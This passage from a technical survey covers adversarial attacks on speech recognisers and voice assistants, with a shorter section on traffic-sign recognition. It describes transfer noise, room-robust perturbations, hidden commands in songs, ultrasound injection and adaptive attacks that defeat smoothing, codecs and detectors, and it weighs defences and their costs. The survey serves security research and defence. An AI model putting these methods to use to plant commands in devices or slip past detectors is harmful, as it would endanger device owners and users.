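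Besides ordinary PGD, they tried three variants meant to improve transfer. Two smooth the gradient from one step to the next. The third, which they call SAGO, ignores the gradient in the silence before and after the speech, so that the attack concentrates on the speech itself, which every recogniser has to use. The table gives the WER on LibriSpeech.

| Surrogate | Victim | Clean WER | PGD, 30 dB | SAGO, 30 dB | PGD, 35 dB | SAGO, 35 dB |
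|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper tiny | Whisper base | 4.5% | 43.8% | 48.1% | 31.8% | 34.4% |
| Whisper base | Whisper tiny | 6.0% | 53.5% | 51.2% | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Speech2Text small | Whisper base | 4.5% | 8.8% | 19.5% | 8.0% | 13.8% |
| Speech2Text large | Whisper base | 4.5% | 14.2% | 29.7% | 11.1% | 19.3% |
| Whisper base | Speech2Text large | 3.1% | 15.8% | 19.5% | 11.3% | 13.7% |
| Speech2Text medium | Speech2Text large | 3.1% | 24.0% | 51.0% | 21.3% | 34.9% |

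Adversarial noise computed on one small Whisper model made the other get about a third of its words wrong at 35 dB, while white noise at the same level had almost no effect. Attacks between the Whisper and Speech2Text families did less damage, but error rates were still several times higher than on clean audio. SAGO strengthened attacks most when the noise was computed on a Speech2Text model. At 30 dB, it roughly doubled the damage that noise from Speech2Text large did to Whisper base.

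These results are consistent with the failure of the muting sounds. To spoil a transcript, the noise only has to disturb patterns that both models use for ordinary words, and Raina and colleagues argue that the models share no such pattern for the end token. However, Gao and colleagues tested only the two smallest Whisper models, and larger ones made fewer errors even when Olivier and Raj had full access to them. The WERs in the table are therefore a poor guide to how the same noise would affect Whisper large.

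The choice of surrogate and the number of steps may matter as much as the victim. In Olivier and colleagues' study, noise at 30 dB from two pretrained surrogates raised Speech2Text's WER to 63.3%. In the table above, noise from Whisper base at the same level raised the WER of Speech2Text large to no more than 19.5%. The comparison is rough because the recordings, model versions and goals differ. But Olivier and colleagues also ran 200 times as many steps, so a weak transfer result can mean that the attacker stopped too early.

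### Changing the speech without a surrogate

An attack that doesn't depend on any model's weights doesn't need to transfer. One example is the Kenansville attack, which removes the weakest frequencies from a recording. According to Abdullah and colleagues, it takes about 15 queries and a few seconds per recording, works on six systems and needs no knowledge of the model. It cannot make a recogniser output a sentence the attacker chooses. Several members of the survey team had developed the attack, and their survey recommends this kind of attack as a more realistic threat than optimised noise.

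In Olivier and Raj's independent test, however, the attack had little effect at SNRs above 20 dB. It degrades the recording itself, so it can be applied to almost any recogniser. But this also makes it resemble ordinary distortion, which newer recognisers tolerate better.

Liao and colleagues' resynthesis attack, from June 2026, goes further and replaces the whole waveform, using a vocoder (software that turns the altered features back into sound). Whether the result is still a small perturbation depends on how the change is measured. The vocoder need not reproduce the original samples, so the two waveforms may differ greatly even if they sound alike. For example, if a 200 Hz tone is delayed by 2.5 milliseconds, or half a cycle, a listener hears the same tone. But each sample has the opposite sign, so the difference has twice the tone's amplitude and the SNR is −6 dB.

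Such a change is enormous by the norms used to limit noise in the other attacks. Listeners in a test might still hear the same words in the same voice, with no obvious fault. If so, resynthesis may produce an adversarial example in the broad sense, but its success rate cannot be compared with one for noise at 35 dB. It also provides little evidence about whether the recogniser would withstand a small addition to the original recording.

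## Do attacks survive loudspeakers, rooms and commercial products?

In most of the attacks described so far, the recogniser received the audio as a file. To fool a smart speaker or a phone, an attacker usually has to play the recording through a loudspeaker, and the sound changes several times before it reaches the recogniser.

### What a room does to a perturbation

*AS2T* (2022), a paper on attacks against software that identifies people by their voices, explains that loudspeakers and microphones strengthen some frequencies and weaken others. These devices also add electronic noise. In *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) note that these effects and background noise degrade the fine detail of a perturbation, so an attack that works as an audio file may fail when played through a loudspeaker.

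The device's software may change the sound further. According to Abdullah and colleagues, recognisers often keep only the segments that contain speech and filter out high frequencies. Some services also compress the audio, which discards faint detail. Recognisers process audio in short frames, typically starting a new one every 10 milliseconds, or 160 samples. In a file, the attacker knows where each frame begins, but if a microphone is already listening, the sound can start anywhere within a frame, which slightly changes the features.

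Echo is the easiest of these effects to describe mathematically. A room's impulse response h is what the microphone would record if the loudspeaker played a single click, which is the click itself followed by its echoes. For a recording x, the microphone picks up

recorded(n) = Σ over m of [ x(m) · h(n − m) ],

so each recorded sample is a weighted sum of the current sample and earlier ones. Suppose there is one echo, half as strong as the direct sound, that arrives 10 milliseconds later because it has travelled 3.4 metres further. A tone at 1,000 Hz goes through exactly ten cycles in that time, so the echo adds to the direct sound and raises its amplitude to 1.5 times the original. A tone at 1,050 Hz goes through ten and a half cycles, so the echo partly cancels the direct sound and halves its amplitude. Two equally strong tones now differ by a factor of three. A real room has many echoes,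 and their pattern changes when somebody moves the microphone.

The echo affects the speech as much as the added noise, so the SNR hardly changes. But the words usually remain recognisable, while a perturbation computed for exact sample values may stop working. Qin and colleagues tested this in simulated rooms, where Lingvo's WER on unaltered speech was 15.42%, about three times its rate on files. Carlini and Wagner's attack and Qin and colleagues' own masking attack had both succeeded every time on files, but neither ever succeeded in the simulated rooms.

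### Computing noise for many rooms at once

The usual solution is to compute a perturbation that works on average across many rooms. Qin and colleagues generated 1,000 random rooms on a computer and minimised

the average over rooms r of loss(f(r(x + δ)), t),

where r(x + δ) is the altered recording as heard in room r, f is the recogniser and t is the target sentence. At each step, the program picked a room at random, passed the recording through it and used the resulting gradient. The method came from vision, where other researchers had used it to make a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier mistook for a rifle from almost every angle.

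In 100 new simulated rooms, the attack produced the exact target 63% of the time. A looser limit on the noise raised this to 65%, and hiding the noise under the speech (masking) lowered it to 50%. The noise was no longer hard to hear. All listeners noticed it without masking and 83% noticed it with masking, compared with 6% who reported noise in the clean audio. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their perturbations did not fully work through a real loudspeaker.

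The perturbation gets louder because it has to work under many conditions instead of one. If a room weakens a frequency that the attack relies on, the perturbation needs enough strength at other frequencies to make up for it. In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) hid spoken commands in music. As they made the songs robust to stronger random noise, the songs sounded less like the originals and more like the commands. When they used silence in place of a song, the result sounded so much like the command that any listener could easily notice it.

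Attacks on images involve the same trade-off. Qin and colleagues cite an earlier study in which attacks on photographed images needed over 16 times as much distortion as attacks on image files.

### Speech tests from 2018 to 2020

*Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (Yakura and Sakuma, 2018) described one of the first attacks to fool a neural speech recogniser, DeepSpeech, through a loudspeaker. According to Qin and colleagues, the attack worked well on phrases of two or three words but not on full sentences, and in one case the added noise was stronger than the original audio. *IMPERIO* (Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues, 2019) extended the 2018 masking attack on Kaldi to rooms the attacker has never seen. The 2020 Devil's Whisper attack hid commands in songs and targeted commercial voice assistants.

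| Test | Recogniser | Setting and distance | SNR | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Kaldi | Meeting room, 16 × 8 m, at 1.5 m | 1.3 to 1.7 dB | 60 to 96%, for two commands on three loudspeakers |
| Qin and colleagues | Lingvo | 100 simulated rooms | – | 50 to 65%, for 100 recordings |
| Schönherr and colleagues, without masking | Kaldi | Laboratory, 8 × 7 m, at about 3 m | 3 to 8 dB (segmental) | 0 to 5 of 20 recordings |
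| Devil's Whisper | Four voice assistants | Rooms of 12 and 20 m², at 5 cm to 2 m | 9 to 12 dB | At least one working clip for 39 of 40 commands |

None of the reported noise levels is small. In CommanderSong, the SNR was 1.3 to 1.7 dB, which means the noise had more than 80% of the music's amplitude. When Yuan and colleagues fed their songs to Kaldi as files, the SNR was 14 to 18.6 dB. They describe this as a perturbation of less than 4%, but that figure refers to power, and the noise still had 12 to 20% of the music's amplitude.

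CommanderSong's success rates are also less impressive than they look. Yuan and colleagues define the success rate as the share of the command's words that Kaldi transcribed correctly, so the rate would probably be lower for a device that needs every word to be right. They also recorded the sound with an iPhone 6S and passed the recording to Kaldi as a file, rather than testing a real voice-controlled device.

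In a survey of 204 people, about 65% noticed something abnormal in these songs, but nobody could make out a word of the command. Many blamed the loudspeaker or thought the song came from a radio, so listeners can notice such an attack without recognising it as one.

### IMPERIO's tests in real rooms

Schönherr and colleagues used a stricter criterion that required Kaldi to transcribe the target sentence without error. They made 20 altered recordings for each condition, discarded those too distorted to play, and played the rest five times each. The attack had full access to Kaldi's weights.

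They varied the echo in their laboratory with adjustable walls and measured it by reverberation time, the time a sound takes to fade by 60 dB. At a reverberation time of 0.42 seconds, 5 of the 20 recordings produced the exact target. This was the best result in the study, but its 95% confidence interval is wide, about 11 to 47%. The same method succeeded with one recording at 0.51 seconds and none at 0.65 seconds.

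Simulating longer echoes during the attack made the results more consistent: two of 20 recordings succeeded at each reverberation time. But the noise was stronger, with the segmental SNR falling from 7.6 dB to 3.2 dB, and the computation took about four times as long. When the researchers also hid the noise under the speech, only the version with long simulated echoes worked, on two recordings out of 20.

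They then tested the attack in a lecture room, a meeting room and an office. With a clear path between the loudspeaker and the microphone, one or two recordings out of 20 succeeded in each room. With the path blocked, none worked in the lecture room or the meeting room, but one still worked in the office with the loudspeaker outside the room and the door open.

Experiments by Schönherr and colleagues suggest that an attacker didn't need to know the room. Across speech, music and birdsong, perturbations computed for rooms in general succeeded completely with 6 recordings out of 60, and so did those tailored to the laboratory. They conclude that an attacker does better without knowledge of the room, because the general perturbations had lower error rates against the target, but the equal number of complete successes doesn't support this.

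They also argue that low success rates matter little to an attacker, who can compute many versions and use the one that works best. This is reasonable if the attacker can test the versions beforehand on the same recogniser in a similar room.

### Commercial voice assistants

Of these tests, Devil's Whisper provides the strongest evidence about products, because the devices themselves had to respond. In October 2019, the researchers attacked Google Assistant, Google Home, Microsoft Cortana and Amazon Echo with ten commands each, such as "Echo, open my door". They developed the noise on other models and used the companies' online speech services to improve it. They counted a command as successful if at least one altered clip made the device respond as it would to a person.

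By this measure, the attack succeeded with 39 of the 40 commands. The researchers also played one clip for each working command 30 times, which better shows how reliable the attack was.

| Product | Commands with a working clip | Share of repeated plays that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Google Assistant | 10 of 10 | 40% |
| Microsoft Cortana | 10 of 10 | 49% |
| Amazon Echo | 10 of 10 | 59% |
| Google Home | 9 of 10 | 69% |

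Success varied widely by command. "Echo, what is the weather?" worked 30 times out of 30, while "Okay Google, open YouTube" worked only four times on Google Assistant. Most tests took place within 50 centimetres of the device, although one command reached the Echo from two metres.

For comparison, the researchers played the same songs with an ordinary computer-generated voice speaking the command. The devices almost always ignored the voice when it was about as loud as the adversarial noise. When it was loud enough to work about as often as the attack, 43% of listeners recognised more than half the words on first hearing. Nobody did so with the adversarial clips, though about two thirds heard noise in them. According to the project's website, *devil whisper*, listeners find a hidden command easier to understand once they know what it is.

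In these tests, the altered songs played at 65 to 75 dB in rooms with about 50 dB of background noise. A perturbation 40 dB quieter than the audio is enough to spoil many of Whisper's transcripts when the audio is fed in as a file, but in these rooms it would have been 15 to 25 dB quieter than the background noise. All four tests in the first table also tried to produce chosen sentences, so they do not show how well untargeted perturbations work when played in a room. Those may do better because any transcription error counts as success.

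Clips that fooled a research model did not always fool a commercial product. Devil's Whisper tested CommanderSong's clips, which had worked on Kaldi, against the assistants. It tried eight commands ten times each, and none was triggered. CommanderSong had done better against a dictation app from iFLYTEK, which transcribed two of three short commands every time. The clip for "open the door" also worked on the app when played from a YouTube video up to half a metre away and from a simulated radio broadcast.

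Products from the same company can also differ in vulnerability. Devil's Whisper found working clips for only four of its ten commands on Amazon's online transcription service, but for all ten on the Echo. The researchers suggest that Amazon set a lower threshold for accepting commands on the Echo. Designing a device to respond to voices across a noisy room may also make it more likely to accept adversarial clips.

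Clips that fooled Apple's Siri in January 2019 had stopped working by July, while the study was still under way, probably because Apple had updated Siri. These success rates therefore apply to the 2019 versions of the assistants and are weak evidence about current ones.

More recent work has also used controlled conditions. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) describes a collection of attacks recorded with three loudspeakers, costing about $50 to $300, and three kinds of microphone. The recordings were made at a distance of 30 centimetres in a soundproof studio to keep out background noise. The attacks targeted research models that identify who is speaking, so they don't show how often an attack would succeed against a commercial speech recogniser.

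### Attacks on the microphone

Some of the best-known attacks on voice assistants do not exploit the recognition model at all. DolphinAttack, from 2017, sends a spoken command as ultrasound. The transmitter varies the strength of an ultrasonic tone in step with the command m(t), giving the signal

s(t) = (1 + m(t)) · cos(2πFt),

where F is a frequency above 20,000 Hz. An ideal microphone would pass this on unchanged, and a filter would remove it. Real microphones are slightly nonlinear, so their output also contains a small amount of s(t)². Squaring the signal gives

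s(t)² = ½(1 + m(t))² + ½(1 + m(t))² · cos(4πFt).

The first part contains the original command, m(t), at audible frequencies, while the second part is still ultrasound. The microphone in effect turns the ultrasound back into speech, which the recogniser transcribes correctly.

Even a perfect recogniser would obey a command sent by ultrasound, so the attack is not evidence that recognition models are fragile. Schönherr and colleagues note that the attacker needs an ultrasound transmitter near the device and has to adapt the attack to the microphone. According to Yuan and colleagues, filtering out the ultrasound stops it. Commands sent by laser also exploit the microphone, which responds to light as if it were sound, so a better recognition model would not prevent them either. Better microphones would not stop adversarial noise at ordinary audible frequencies.

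### Altered road signs

Road signs are the closest parallel in vision, because a car's camera records them from varying distances and angles and in different light. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues introduced RP2, an attack that uses printed stickers to make a recognition model misread or overlook a sign. Like the noise in the loudspeaker tests, the stickers are not small perturbations. They are plainly visible, though drivers might take them for graffiti.

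*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), an early test on a commercial product, reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a car's recognition system in real driving conditions. But it tested only one system, and a later comparison of several cars had very different results.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. They reproduced RP2 and two other attacks, SIB and FTE, all meant to hide a sign from the system. The stickers for each attack were developed on two public models, since the attackers could not inspect the cars' software. The researchers drove toward stop signs and 25 mph signs on an empty rooftop car park in sunny weather. Not every car recognised both kinds of sign, so each attack had ten combinations of car, sign and public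 model, and the researchers tried each combination three times.

| Attack | Success on unfamiliar research models, in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. FTE failed completely, although it had transferred best between research models and had fooled one unnamed car in its own paper. The two successful attacks both involved the stop sign and the same car, and both worked in all three runs. A product can therefore be highly vulnerable to one attack while resisting nearly identical ones.

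### Why did the cars do better than the research models?

Wang and colleagues suggest that memory is a major reason. They showed the cars a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute, and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars had retained the sign. These systems apparently store a sign's type and position until the car has passed it.

If a system remembers earlier detections, hiding a sign from it is harder, but making it see a false one is easier. Suppose the system has k independent chances to detect a sign, and an attack fools it with probability p each time. A hiding attack has to succeed every time, which has probability pᵏ. A false-sign attack has to succeed only once, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.9 and k = 10, the hiding attack works only 35% of the time, while the false-sign attack works almost every time. These figures are only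 illustrative, because consecutive camera images are not independent. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from a reported range of about 50 to 90% to 6.6% or less, even though the attacker had full access to the model.

But memory doesn't explain the pattern among the four cars. The only car that didn't remember signs resisted every attack, and the car that the attacks fooled did remember them. Poor transfer from the public models to the cars' software probably explains much of the difference. The low speed may also have helped the cars, because it gave them more time to detect the sign than they would have on a road. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the 50 metres to the sign, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 mph.

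An attacker trying to plant a command in a voice assistant needs only one success. If each play works 40% of the time, as it did on Google Assistant, and the plays are independent, three plays give a 78% chance of at least one success, though each play gives somebody another chance to notice the noise. Hiding a whole conversation from transcription requires disrupting the recogniser continuously, while people move around and the echoes change.

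## Which defences help, and at what cost?

Most of the recognisers in the tests above had no defence against adversarial noise. Developers can retrain a recogniser, clean up recordings before transcription, or try to detect and reject altered recordings. These measures usually make the recogniser less accurate on clean speech, and many protect it less than they appeared to in their first tests.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

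The simplest way to test a defence is to collect perturbations that fool the undefended model and count how many still work once the defence is in place. This proves little, because an attacker who knows about the defence can compute new perturbations that take it into account. Even this adaptive attack can fail on a model that is still vulnerable if the defence interferes with the gradient used to compute the perturbations.

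Some defences make a model appear safe by removing the gradient that attacks such as PGD follow, which researchers call gradient masking. Suppose a program rounds every audio sample to the nearest 0.01 before passing it to the recogniser. A sample of 0.0234 becomes 0.02, and a tiny change leaves it at 0.02, so the gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction in which to change the sample. But raising the sample to 0.0251 makes it round to 0.03, which may be enough to cause an error.

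Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences for image classifiers from a single conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Some used steps like rounding, some added randomness, and some used such long chains of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded. For rounding, the attacker can run the defence normally but compute the gradient as if the defence had left the input unchanged. This gradient is slightly wrong but usually good enough, because the defence's output resembles its input. For randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, as Qin and colleagues did with their simulated rooms. With such methods, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training did not mask gradients, and still gave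 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

They also list four warning signs of masked gradients: a one-step attack does better than PGD, a black-box attack does better than a white-box one, some attacks fail even with unlimited noise, or raising the noise limit doesn't make an attack more successful.

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with adaptive tests, but the tests were often weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) circumvented all 13 of the published defences it examined. One was a group of image classifiers trained to differ from one another, with a reported accuracy of 48% under attack. Tripling PGD's step size lowered this to 26%, and running 250 steps instead of ten lowered it to 10%. Repeated runs and a second kind of attack brought it to zero. None of this required new techniques. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that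 adaptive attacks can't be automated and that each defence needs an attack tailored to it. A defence's reported robustness is therefore an upper limit on its true robustness, and a better attack may lower it.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses random noise to drown out adversarial noise. For an image classifier, it works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the input and add fresh Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to each.
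2. Run the classifier on every copy.
3. Output the label that comes up most often.

This procedure comes with a mathematical guarantee. If a share p of all possible noisy copies gets the winning label, and p is more than half, then no perturbation with an L2 norm below

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the winner. This is the flat-boundary formula for the distance to the nearest error, with p = 1 − μ. A flat boundary is the worst case here, so the guarantee holds for boundaries of any shape. The classifier can only estimate p by sampling, however. To be 95% confident that p is at least 99%, it needs about 300 runs that all agree.

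Transcripts are harder to combine than labels. Suppose three noisy copies of a recording give "please lock the front door", "please clock front door" and "please lock the front of the door". The second transcript is missing a word and the third has two extra, so a vote on the fifth word would compare "door", nothing and "of". A program first has to align the transcripts so that each "door" is compared with the other two. A vote then gives the right sentence here, but it can sometimes produce a sentence that is in none of the transcripts. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) is an early attempt to extend the method to speech.

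Olivier and Raj tried smoothing on Whisper base, without retraining it.

| Whisper base | Clean WER | PGD at 40 dB | PGD at 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 3.4% | 80.4% | 90.3% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.02 | 9.6% | 21.4% | 35.6% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.03 | 18.9% | 27.8% | 37.6% |

Smoothing, which adds random noise to the input, removed about three quarters of the errors under attack at 40 dB when the noise had a standard deviation (σ) of 0.02, but it nearly tripled the error rate on clean speech. For speech with a root mean square amplitude of 0.05, this noise is only 8 dB quieter than the speech and has 40 times the amplitude of the adversarial noise. Increasing σ to 0.03 made every reported result worse. The defence may work better on larger Whisper models, which tolerate random noise better.

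Smoothing at σ = 0.02 adds 6.2 points to the WER on a clean recording and lowers it by 59 points on a recording attacked at 40 dB. It therefore reduces the total number of errors only if more than about 10% of recordings are attacked. An operator might still use smoothing when attacks are rarer if errors caused by an attacker did far more harm than ordinary ones.

The figures under attack may also be too low. Olivier and Raj do not report how many noisy copies they combined, or whether PGD averaged its gradient over the random noise, as an adaptive attack should.

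The mathematical guarantee doesn't cover these attacks. For the ten-second recording in the earlier examples, noise 40 dB below the speech has an L2 norm of 0.2. With σ = 0.02 and p = 99%, the guarantee extends only to 0.047, or about 53 dB below the speech. Extending it to 0.2 would require p to differ from 1 by less than one part in 10²³, which no realistic number of runs could confirm. For a whole transcript, p is also likely to be low, because transcripts of noisy copies of a long sentence often differ by a word or two. The improvement at 40 dB is therefore an experimental result that a stronger attack could reduce.

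The guarantee also doesn't cover changes with a large L2 norm, even if listeners would accept them. The sound that Raina and colleagues used to silence Whisper can have a norm of about 2, more than 40 times the guaranteed distance. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes Shadow Attack, which exploits this gap in image classifiers by making changes that are too large for the guarantee to cover but that people don't notice. The defended classifier then certifies its wrong answer as robust.

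### Adversarial training for speech

Adversarial training makes image classifiers more robust but less accurate on clean images. Its use in speech recognition has been limited because computing attacks on long recordings takes a lot of computation. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) applied it to four speech models, including Whisper medium and Whisper large-v3-turbo, in Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. In the scenario studied, an organisation fine-tunes a public model on its own recordings and keeps the new weights secret.

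Keeping the fine-tuned models secret gave little protection on its own. Noise computed on the public models, without querying the fine-tuned ones, raised the fine-tuned models' average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%. The noise was 27 dB below the speech, or about 4.5% of its amplitude, and Nafez and colleagues acknowledge that it may be faintly audible in pauses.

Standard adversarial training lowered the average WER under the transferred attack to 42.8% but raised the clean WER to 20.3%. The researchers then trained on noise computed against the original public model, as this attacker's noise would be, instead of against the model being trained. They combined this with noise computed from both models' gradients and added a penalty that keeps the encoder's output for an attacked recording close to the public model's output for the clean one. The model trained with this combined method,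 TransferBreaker, had a WER of 27.8% under the transferred attack and 18.9% on clean speech.

The table compares these methods on Whisper medium in Polish, all with noise at 27 dB. It also includes two programs that clean the recording before an ordinary fine-tuned model transcribes it. In the fourth column, the attacker knows the defence and trains a similar model on other recordings to compute the noise.

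| Defence | Clean WER | Noise from the public model | Noise from the attacker's similar model | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 9.6% | 86.7% | – | – |
| Denoiser (CleanUNet) | 10.9% | 64.2% | – | – |
| Diffusion purifier | 23.1% | 51.8% | – | – |
| Standard adversarial training | 12.9% | 44.0% | – | 57.0% |
| Training on the public model's noise only | 11.0% | 22.4% | 57.6% | 65.8% |
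| TransferBreaker | 12.0% | 24.2% | 44.1% | 57.5% |

Training only on the public model's noise gave the best protection against that noise but the weakest against a white-box attacker. The model had learned to resist one source of noise rather than adversarial noise in general. TransferBreaker's advantage over standard adversarial training also depends on the attacker. Across Polish and Portuguese, its average WER under the attack from a similar model was 43.1%, compared with 45.0% for standard training. Under white-box attack, the two were within 0.6 points. Nafez and colleagues trained each model only once, so differences this small could be due to chance.

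TransferBreaker raises the average clean WER by 2.5 points but lowers it by 64.8 points under attack with noise from the public model, so it would reduce total errors if more than about 4% of recordings were attacked this way. Each pass through the training data takes about 12 times as long as in ordinary fine-tuning. For Whisper medium and 30 hours of Polish speech, four passes took 21 hours on one consumer graphics card. The defended model runs as fast as an undefended one. In tests with background chatter and telephone compression, its WER also rose less than the ordinary model's.

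These experiments cover only untargeted noise added to the waveform. Liao and colleagues report that their resynthesis attack remained effective against several training-based defences.

### Cleaning the recording first

Cleaning a recording before transcription is attractive because the recogniser can stay the same. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists compression, smoothing, downsampling and AudioPure among the methods. AudioPure uses a diffusion model, which removes noise step by step and may remove the adversarial noise too.

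In the Polish test, the denoiser raised the WER only slightly on clean speech but left it at 64.2% under attack. The diffusion purifier did somewhat better under attack but more than doubled the WER on clean speech. The Portuguese results followed the same pattern. The attacker did not account for either cleaning program, as in Wong and Shen's test of a low-pass filter, so an adaptive attack would probably have raised the WER further.

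Prescott and colleagues show how much the choice of attack can matter. They tested neural codecs, which compress speech by replacing short stretches of sound with the nearest entries in a learned codebook, then use further codebooks to restore some of the lost detail. The compression should discard faint adversarial noise, but choosing the nearest entry is a kind of rounding, so it also masks the gradient that some attacks rely on.

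In the first pair of columns below, PGD did not account for the codec and could change each sample by at most 0.001. In the second pair, the attack accounted for the codec and the limit was 0.005. As Athalye and colleagues recommend, this attack treated the codec as if it left the sound unchanged and averaged over random noise.

| Processing before transcription | Whisper, PGD, 0.001 | Wav2Vec2, PGD, 0.001 | Whisper, adaptive, 0.005 | Wav2Vec2, adaptive, 0.005 |
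|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 10.1% | – | – |
| MP3 | 19.6% | 17.5% | 59.2% | 21.5% |
| Opus | 19.2% | 16.7% | 21.9% | 21.9% |
| EnCodec | 10.5% | 5.7% | 7.1% | 6.9% |
| DAC | 11.1% | 6.3% | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Mimi | 8.9% | 5.2% | 7.0% | 5.2% |

MP3 and Opus at these low bitrates damaged the speech so much that Wav2Vec2 made more errors with them than with no defence. The neural codecs looked excellent in both tests, but the Whisper results contain one of the warning signs. With EnCodec, an adaptive attack designed to account for the codec did less damage than an attack that didn't, even though its noise limit was five times as high. The attacker could have reused the quieter noise, so the adaptive attack must have missed much better perturbations.

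Prescott and colleagues then replaced the choice of the nearest codebook entry with a weighted average of all entries while computing the noise. For a sound r and entries e₁, e₂ and so on, the weight of entry j is

wⱼ = exp(−‖r − eⱼ‖² / τ) / Σ over k of exp(−‖r − eₖ‖² / τ).

If two entries have squared distances of 1 and 2 from the sound, their weights are 73% and 27% when τ = 1, but the nearer one gets over 99.99% when τ = 0.1. The attack starts near τ = 1, where small changes to the sound shift the weights and give a useful gradient. It gradually lowers τ toward 0.1, which makes the calculation behave more like the real codec. The researchers still used the real codec for the final test. This attack caused much higher error rates at low and intermediate levels of detail, where the codecs had seemed most effective. The researchers did not tune it for each codec, so worst-case error rates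 may be even higher.

### Detecting altered recordings

A detector flags suspicious recordings without changing the transcript, but it can raise false alarms on clean speech. If one upload in 10,000 is adversarial, a detector that catches every attack but also flags 1% of clean recordings raises about 100 false alarms for each attack it catches. Reading the transcript may not reveal an attack. In one example from Nafez and colleagues, Whisper replaced a Portuguese sentence about a late train with a subtitle credit and "thank you for watching".

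Temporal Dependency, a detector from 2019, transcribes the first part of a recording separately and checks whether the result matches the start of the full transcript. Its inventors tested it with adaptive attacks, but these sometimes failed even with no limit on the noise, which suggested to Tramèr and colleagues that the attacks were flawed. Tramèr and colleagues computed noise that made the model transcribe the whole recording as the target sentence, and its first quarter, half and three quarters as the matching openings of that sentence. This fooled the detector, even when the detector cut the recording at a random point.

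Temporal Dependency still scored well when Pizarro and colleagues tested it in 2026, six years after Tramèr and colleagues had shown how to evade it, because the test attacks were not designed to do so. The tests used AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen adversarial recording as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Temporal Dependency scored 0.81 to 0.96, and DistriBlock, which measures how uncertain the recogniser is about each token, scored 0.94 to 0.99.

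### Precision-Varying Prediction

Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP), a defence by Pizarro and colleagues, runs the speech recognition model in a number format picked at random for each recording: 32-bit FP32, 16-bit FP16 or 16-bit BF16. The formats round numbers differently. Near 1, neighbouring numbers are about 0.001 apart in FP16 and 0.008 apart in BF16, while the gaps in FP32 are thousands of times smaller. Pizarro and colleagues found that switching formats rarely changes the transcript of clean speech but often breaks a targeted attack. The model needs no retraining.

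The method did not reduce Whisper's accuracy on clean speech, but it made a recurrent recogniser trained in FP16 less accurate. That model's WER was about 2.9% in FP16 and 3.8% when the format was random. The table shows how often Carlini and Wagner's attack still made Whisper produce the exact target sentence.

| Format used for training and attack | Run in FP32 | Run in FP16 | Run in BF16 | Random format |
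|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 100% | 28% | 39% | 56% |
| FP16 | 69% | 92% | 57% | 73% |
| BF16 | 37% | 12% | 100% | 49% |

PVP therefore stopped between a quarter and half of the attacks. A random choice among three formats matches the attacker's format a third of the time, so an attacker who can try again will soon succeed. Preventing the exact target transcript also does not restore the speaker's words. When the Wav2Vec2-based model trained in FP32 ran in BF16, 83% of the transcripts differed from the target, but on average about three quarters of the attacker's words remained. Pizarro and colleagues did not test untargeted noise, which may survive a change of format better because any wrong transcript counts as a success.

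PVP can also detect attacks by transcribing each recording in all three formats and measuring how much the transcripts differ. Its AUROC was 0.91 to 0.98 on the Wav2Vec2-based and recurrent models but only 0.77 to 0.86 on Whisper, where PVP did worse than the three other detectors in the comparison. It takes 0.08 seconds per recording, compared with 7.36 seconds for a detector that repeatedly adds random noise.

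An adaptive attacker can defeat both versions by computing noise that minimises the average loss toward the target across all three formats. If all three then produce the target, there is no difference to detect. On three German Wav2Vec2-based models, the attack succeeded every time and reduced the AUROC to 0.47 or 0.48, no better than guessing. The noise was only about 1 to 2 dB louder than in the ordinary attack. In earlier work on vision, Tramèr and colleagues similarly averaged the outputs of three classifiers with different precisions and cut the group's accuracy to 1.5%.

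Combining PVP with DistriBlock made the adaptive attack much louder. The attack still evaded one combination, which measures the recogniser's uncertainty in all three formats, but the segmental SNR fell from between 17 and 19 dB to between −0.5 and 3.6 dB. At that level the noise is about as strong as the speech, so it is no longer a small perturbation. The result is promising but preliminary, because Pizarro and colleagues did not run the adaptive attack on Whisper and ran it for only 1,000 steps, compared with 4,000 for the ordinary attack. A longer search might find quieter noise.

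## What does a success rate show about real-world risk?

A defence that makes a recogniser less accurate is worthwhile only if attacks are likely enough, and published success rates do not measure that likelihood. Olivier and Raj made Whisper large output a chosen sentence in 82.4% of attempts, but they had the model's weights, supplied the altered audio as files and used only 17 recordings, all of people reading aloud. Changing any of these conditions can change the success rate.

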